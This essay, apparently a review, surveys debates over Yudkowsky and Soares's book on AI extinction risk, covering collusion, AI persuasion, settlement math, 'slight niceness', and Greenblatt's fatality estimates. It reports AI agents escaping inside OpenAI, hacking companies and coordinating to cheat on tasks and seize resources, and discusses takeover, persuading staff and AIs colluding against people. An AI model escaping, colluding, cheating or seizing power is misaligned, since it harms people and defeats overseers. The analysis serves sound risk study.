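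People would be more likely to realize they were in a conflict if AI improved gradually. Kraus complains that Yudkowsky and Soares assume a sharp divide between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first one that could kill everyone, without making clear why they expect it. Clara Collier made a similar complaint in her review for *Asterisk* magazine. Yudkowsky and Soares's best precedent for a sudden jump is the board game Go, where, as MIRI notes, AI went in a year from never winning a match against the worst professionals to never losing one against the best. But Go is a single game, and an AI that attacked humanity would need many different skills.

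Without a sudden jump in AI capabilities, the first dangerous AI would face people who had seen warning signs and could call on billions of other capable AIs for help. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people wouldn't know how to steer those AIs either, so the AIs might side with each other. Karnofsky agrees that a balance of power between companies or countries wouldn't help if the AIs were willing to cooperate against people. Kraus thinks aligning AIs well enough to prevent widespread collusion may be easier than aligning them perfectly.

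There is now some evidence about this. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien, 2026), a review of the year after the book came out, reports that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, soon reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. Groups of agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and to get resources and internet access. New groups started up after earlier ones had ended. OpenAI did not disclose this until the end of July, and outsiders learned in August that it was worse than the first announcements had implied.

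The Stockfish objection looks weaker after this, because these agents did cooperate to get around limits that people had set. The Sable story also looks less realistic in one respect. Intelligence agencies in the story blame Sable's cyberattacks on human hackers, and nobody suspects an AI of starting the plague. In 2026, people discovered what the agents had done, and a government institute was testing new models for this kind of ability. But the public found out months late, and people may know about a danger and still fail to stop it. Karnofsky compares the situation to a revolution, where people can see signs of trouble for years and the fighting still starts quickly once the rebels think they can win.

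### Whether institutions would hold an AI back

Other critics doubt that intelligence turns into power so easily. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on change in people and organizations than on AI's capabilities. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten argues more bluntly that if an AI designed a vaccine with something harmful hidden in it, the US health secretary would call it fake news and have it banned.

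Institutions can slow an AI that has to ask for permission, but they do less to stop one that breaks into their computers or persuades their staff. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. The canvassers moved people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and the AI moved them by 5.9 points more.

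That is a large margin over professional persuaders. But the conversations were in writing, so the canvassers couldn't use their voices or faces. Persuading an officer to hand over control of a weapon would be much harder, and an AI would have few chances to practice. However, it wouldn't have to persuade most people. A few helpers in the right places might be enough, and it could talk to millions of candidates at once.

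### Settling instead of fighting

Even an AI that expected to win might prefer a deal, because war destroys things that both sides want. Let everything in dispute be worth 1. Suppose the AI would win all of it with probability $p$, and fighting would cost it $c$. It expects $p - c$ from a war, so it should accept any deal that leaves people no more than

$$1 - p + c$$

If the AI has a 90 percent chance of winning and would lose 5 percent of the total by fighting, people can get at most 15 percent in a settlement. If it has a 99.9 percent chance and would lose 0.1 percent by fighting, they can get at most 0.2 percent.

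Whether 0.2 percent is enough depends on what the two sides are dividing. At the population density of Bangladesh, about 1,300 people per square kilometer, 8.3 billion people would take up about 4 percent of the Earth's land, so 0.2 percent of the land would be far too little. But 0.2 percent of the Sun's output is more than four million times the sunlight that falls on Earth. The AI would have the Sun's output to divide only after it had spread through the solar system. While it was confined to Earth, the land and energy that people use would be a much larger share of the resources it could use to grow.

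Rational opponents can also go to war because they disagree about who would win. An AI could try to settle this by showing what it can do, but that could lose it the advantage. If it revealed a flaw in military computers, for example, people would fix the flaw. Some governments might also refuse terms that others would accept. Even if everyone agreed to a deal, people would still need a way to hold the AI to its promise as it grew stronger.

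### Winning without killing

A settlement on very poor terms would leave people alive but disempowered, meaning that humanity had lost control of its future. Karnofsky counts it as a defeat if people are "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained", so his argument could be right even if the book's title is wrong. An AI that had already won would also have less reason to kill people for its own safety, because they would be less of a threat.

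People could also die without any war, as a side effect of what the AI builds. According to *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*, the book predicts that by the time an AI showed how dangerous it was, it would be too late for a last stand. An AI that won could choose whether people lived, and one that cared about them even slightly might choose differently from an indifferent one.

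## Whether an AI might care about people a little

An AI that controlled the solar system would give up so little by sparing Earth that even a tiny preference for people's survival might be enough. The Sun puts out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. A billionth of that is 3.8 × 10¹⁷ watts, roughly twice the sunlight that reaches Earth. If the AI gave people only a trillionth, it couldn't leave Earth its sunlight, but they would still have about 46 kilowatts each, hundreds of times the power a human body uses. They could live in shelters and grow food under lamps.

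Paul Christiano thinks an AI could well have such a preference. It would need only slight niceness, a very small but real weight on people getting what they want.

### Christiano's case

In an exchange with Soares, Christiano defined slight niceness narrowly, as caring whether weak creatures that already exist get what they actually want. Someone who merely liked the look of cows might replace them with better-looking ones, but someone with slight niceness would try to work out what the cows wanted.

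Christiano thinks humanity would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on weak creatures it came across. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* he says people would spend far more than that on many goals, including respect for gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are about 90 percent confident that an AI would give people less than a trillionth. Such an AI would be at least a million times less kind than humans, and he asks what makes humans so unusual.

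Humans are only one example of kindness, and people might be treating their own quirks as universal. Christiano agrees that this would be a mistake with art, because people would ask about art only because they happen to like it. But any species about to build a powerful AI would ask whether the AI would be kind to it, even if the species were not kind itself. One example is weak evidence, but he considers it better than the theoretical arguments that kindness is rare.

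Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to a series of accidents. For example, our ancestors traded favors, weren't clever enough to keep exact track of debts and kinship, and used empathy to predict one another. Christiano replies that a long list of separate causes makes kindness look less like a fluke. If ten independent features of a mind each have a 10 percent chance of producing some kindness, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65 percent. If each chance is one in a million, the total is still only about one in 100,000, and Yudkowsky thinks the chances are about that poor for an AI trained by current methods.

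Christiano thinks AIs have their own reasons to become kind. They learn by imitating people, many of whom are kind, and developers then train them to behave in ways people like. Giving a very small weight to others' wishes would barely reduce an AI's performance in training, so training would do little to remove it. He concedes that kindness would eventually disappear if developers kept training an AI on tasks where being kind was a serious handicap.

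This is a good argument against being nearly certain that an AI would be indifferent to people, but it gives no way to calculate how likely the AI is to care a little. A takeover would also be evidence that training had gone badly. One critic argues that if developers could give an AI lasting concern for people, they could probably have prevented the takeover too. But that is mainly a reason to doubt that the AI would care a lot, because an AI that wanted people to have a trillionth of everything would still have a motive to take the rest.

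### How many people might die

Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 percent. He considers several other causes more likely than indifference. AIs fighting each other might take people's resources to avoid losing, or a fairly weak AI might kill people because it couldn't control them any other way. An AI might also want something incompatible with human survival, such as turning Earth into a giant data center.

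In a comment on the same post, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, first estimated a 50 percent chance that a misaligned AI that took over would kill more than 99 percent of people, and a one in three chance that it would kill everyone. He later lowered the first figure to 20 percent and added a 40 percent chance that it would kill more than half of people.

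While people were debating the book, he gave a fuller estimate in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. The estimate separates deaths during a takeover from deaths afterward.

| Cause of death, given a takeover | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance that everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| The takeover itself | no figure, but 25% of people die on average | 5% |
| Industrial growth afterward | 25% | 15% |
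| An AI that wants people dead or drastically changed | 8% | 4% |

The figures for the takeover itself apply only if industrial growth doesn't kill everyone. Overall, Greenblatt estimates about a 25 percent chance of extinction, with about half of all people dying on average.

If an AI cared about people slightly, that would matter mostly in cases where its industrial growth would otherwise kill them. Greenblatt thinks that keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, so it would lose well under a billionth of what it could eventually get. A very small motive could be enough for the AI to accept that loss, but it wouldn't stop the AI from killing people if their deaths made its takeover more likely to succeed.

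Greenblatt puts the chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive at 85 percent, counting both AIs that care about people and AIs that someone else would reward for sparing them. He thinks the motive wouldn't be enough about one time in five. The AIs might be impatient or racing each other, or they might never get around to such a small priority, as people often don't. He calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, and the result depends heavily on the 85 percent. If that figure were 10 percent, the same method would imply that industrial growth kills most people in about nine out of ten AI takeovers.

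Greenblatt became somewhat less optimistic in the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He raised his estimate of the chance that industrial growth would kill more than half of people to about 35 percent, and kept his estimate for something like extinction at about 25 percent. He gave only a 35 percent chance that AIs would themselves care enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping people alive. Most of his remaining hope is that someone else would pay them to do it.

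### Whether a small weight earns a small share

These estimates assume that an AI that cares slightly about people would give them a small share of its resources. One commenter disputes this, arguing that someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents will buy only peaches rather than fill 1 percent of the pantry with apples.

Suppose an AI has resources $R$, spends $h$ of them on people, and gives people a weight $\varepsilon$ of one billionth. Its satisfaction could take either of these forms:

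$$(1-\varepsilon)\ln(R-h) + \varepsilon \ln h \qquad \text{or} \qquad (R-h) + \varepsilon h$$

The first formula is highest when $h = \varepsilon R$, so a weight of a billionth gives people a billionth of everything. The second is highest when $h = 0$, so people get nothing. The results differ because in the first formula each additional galaxy is worth less to the AI than the one before, while in the second every galaxy is worth the same and the AI always has a better use for its resources than people.

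Greenblatt replies that by slight caring he means a willingness to give up a small share of resources even after learning how much could be done with them. Most humans care in this way, since even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. He accepts that an AI that cared only about how matter ended up arranged would set aside nothing for people. Another commenter finds it very implausible that a superintelligence would be as insensitive to scale as humans are.

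Christiano's case shows that slight niceness is plausible, but it doesn't show which of these forms the niceness would take. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that an AI with messy goals would probably have at least one that never levels off, the second formula is a real danger. But such an AI might also have something like a rule against killing, which it wouldn't weigh against the value of gaining more galaxies.

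### The authors' reply

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI might end up with some preferences that resemble ours, but they don't think this would give people a good future, even a small one.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that alignment isn't a single scale. An AI that behaves nicely 95 percent of the time isn't necessarily 95 percent nice, and won't necessarily give people a respectable share of the future. It may behave well for reasons that stop applying once it can reshape the world. The book imagines a superintelligence with every human value except a desire for novelty, which would repeat the same "best" day forever. The book doesn't predict this outcome, because engineers who could get everything else right would almost surely catch the mistake. The example illustrates how different an AI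 with some of our values is from one that gives all of them a small weight. Only the second would have a reason to set aside a small part of the universe for people to live well in.

The AI's other preferences would also distort a small preference for people. Humans who care about conserving nature might still get rid of mosquitoes that kill children, or at least give an anesthetic to animals that larvae eat alive. Similarly, an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change them. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* includes a parable by Soares in which an AI burns everyone for fuel and fills galaxies with vaguely human-shaped puppets that satisfy drives it picked up in training.

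Even without distortion, a preference for "free people getting what they want" could mean many things. Yudkowsky and Soares give three illustrations, which they don't intend as predictions. An AI might grant every wish within some energy budget, including someone's wish for humanity to be destroyed. It might govern people by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, however much they came to hate them. Or it might upload everyone into a simulation and leave them alone there, allowing the first people to master the system to become permanent dictators. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that caring about people in the right way is a narrow target, and that just missing it could be catastrophic.

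*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also expresses doubt that an AI would pick up preferences just because its training text mentions them. Picking up preferences this way may be peculiar to humans, and perhaps related to peer pressure. An AI that did so without favoring the things people speak well of would care about Hell as much as Heaven.

### Whether people would die or only fail to flourish

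Yudkowsky and Soares list seven ways an AI could misread the preference, and only one, granting people unrestricted wishes, clearly ends with everyone dead. In most of the others, people go on living in a world that is cruel, stagnant or not really theirs. The list is good evidence that slight niceness doesn't guarantee a good future, but it doesn't show that people would die. Their case for that depends on their expectation that an AI would not care about people even in one of these distorted ways.

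Soares said his exchange with Christiano had made him somewhat more inclined to think that a misaligned AI would keep people around and warp them instead of killing them. He thought the argument might support a chance of at least one in a thousand, but wasn't sure what he would conclude.

Christiano argued that helpers can find out whether their help is welcome, and that most people would try something else if the creatures they were trying to help hated it. Soares wasn't convinced that humans care about other creatures in this way. He might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the same $5 could help the fish grow into beings who understood friendship. He also worried that people might welcome each change an AI offered and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start, just as a teenager might commit permanently to a foolish philosophy if given the power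 to do so.

Christiano's argument is stronger on this point. Guiding a species wisely for thousands of years would be very hard, but an AI that cared at all about what people wanted would need far less wisdom to recognize that they don't want it to kill them.

A superintelligence would also understand which of the seven readings people had in mind, but it could still want something else. When a reader asked Soares whether language models that seem to care about people count against his view, he answered that predicting what a caring person would say is little evidence of caring. An AI's understanding would help only if its preference referred to what people mean. Current training may push models toward such a preference, because they do better when they work out what a user intended than when they follow a request too literally.

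Yudkowsky and Soares agree that an AI could in principle have the goal of doing what people mean, and that developers wouldn't have to write out every human value to give it that goal. But they think current methods are far too crude to do this reliably. That is a strong objection to relying on this goal as an AI's main one. However, an AI would be slightly nice if just one of its many goals happened to take this form, and that could happen without a reliable method.

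An AI that starts out caring a little about people might not keep caring as it grows more capable. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, expects an idea like "what existing weak creatures want" to stop making sense to a mind as it comes to understand the world better. People who stop believing in sky gods don't feel cruel for ignoring what the gods want, and an AI might come to see human wants in a similar way. Greenblatt answers that most humans, however long they thought about it, would still want to preserve people who wanted to live. Neither prediction has much evidence, because nobody has seen a mind change as much as a superintelligence might.

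A process that left an AI slightly kind might also leave it slightly cruel. Another commenter asked Christiano why an AI with a trillionth of human kindness wouldn't also have a trillionth of the human enjoyment of power over others, and said that in that case he might prefer that it killed everyone. Christiano answered that he sees nothing an AI would gain from spite, so he thinks training favors it far less in AIs than evolution did in humans. The commenter replied that an AI might develop spite by competing against other AIs during training.

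### Parents, curiosities and relics

Some people hope an AI will feel a stronger attachment and treat humanity as its parents. *Will AI treat us as its "parents"?* points out that nearly every species of mammal and bird looks after its offspring, but grown offspring rarely look after their parents. Humans came to care for their parents partly because grown children who stayed with their families helped to raise their siblings, and grandparents helped to raise the next generation. Nothing similar shaped AIs. If an AI did develop some version of filial duty, it might keep people alive against their will, or give one last generation a modestly comfortable home but prevent them from having children.

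In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could learn about the world without feeling curious, just as chess programs win without any drive to win. Even a curious AI could probably use the matter people are made of to build minds that interested it more, since humans are almost never the most efficient means to an end. An AI that valued its own history could keep a digital record of people without keeping anyone alive.

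These replies are more convincing than the reply to slight niceness. An AI that wanted interesting minds or a record of its past could get them from something other than living people. But if it wanted existing people to get what they want, it couldn't replace them with anything else.

### Whether someone else might pay

An AI that did not care about people might still preserve them if it expected something in return. It could store scans of human brains in case it later met aliens who wanted to buy them. Or it might spare people because it suspected that it was in a simulation. Humans or aliens who had survived their own AIs could simulate AIs that wrongly believed they had defeated their makers, and reward the ones that spared them. David Matolcsi's post *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* traces the simulation idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson.

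The low cost of sparing people makes the bet look attractive. Suppose the AI thinks it is in a simulation with probability $p$. It would gain $g$ for showing mercy if it is, and mercy would cost it $c$ if it isn't. It should spare people when

$$pg > (1-p)c$$

If an AI would give up a billionth of a universe by sparing humanity, and would be rewarded with a millionth of one for doing so in a simulation, it should spare humanity when it thinks the chance that it is in a simulation is more than about one in a thousand.

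Soares replies that an AI would need a reason to expect payment for saving humanity in particular. Anyone rich enough to pay would have countless other things to spend the money on. Friendly aliens might buy the scans, but people would already be dead, and their future would depend on how competent and compassionate the aliens were. He claims that people would lose nearly all of the part of the universe they could have reached, not that they would get nothing.

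Buyers might not want people to be free. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes suggests that some would prefer a perfectly preserved copy of humanity to one that had spent millions of years in a small enclosure. Others might want a zoo. Greenblatt would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted something people considered as bad as death. Soares's objection is a good reason not to count on a buyer, but it doesn't rule one out, because the price could be very low and one buyer might be enough.

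Yudkowsky and Soares say they only "mostly" expect a superintelligence to just kill us. It might keep records of people and occasionally run copies of them. The most plausible way they know of for humanity to go on living is that distant aliens buy such a record and run digital people for their own purposes, which would make it debatable whether everyone had died.

Some of the disagreement over the numbers is about what counts as death. Soares says most people he meets would count it as death if an AI destroyed their bodies and later ran a copy of their brains. Greenblatt doesn't count uploading as death if the person agreed to it or would accept it after thinking it over. But he does count it as death if an AI rewires someone's brain without consent and turns them into a very different person, so he would count people as dead in some of the futures where Yudkowsky and Soares imagine them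 surviving.
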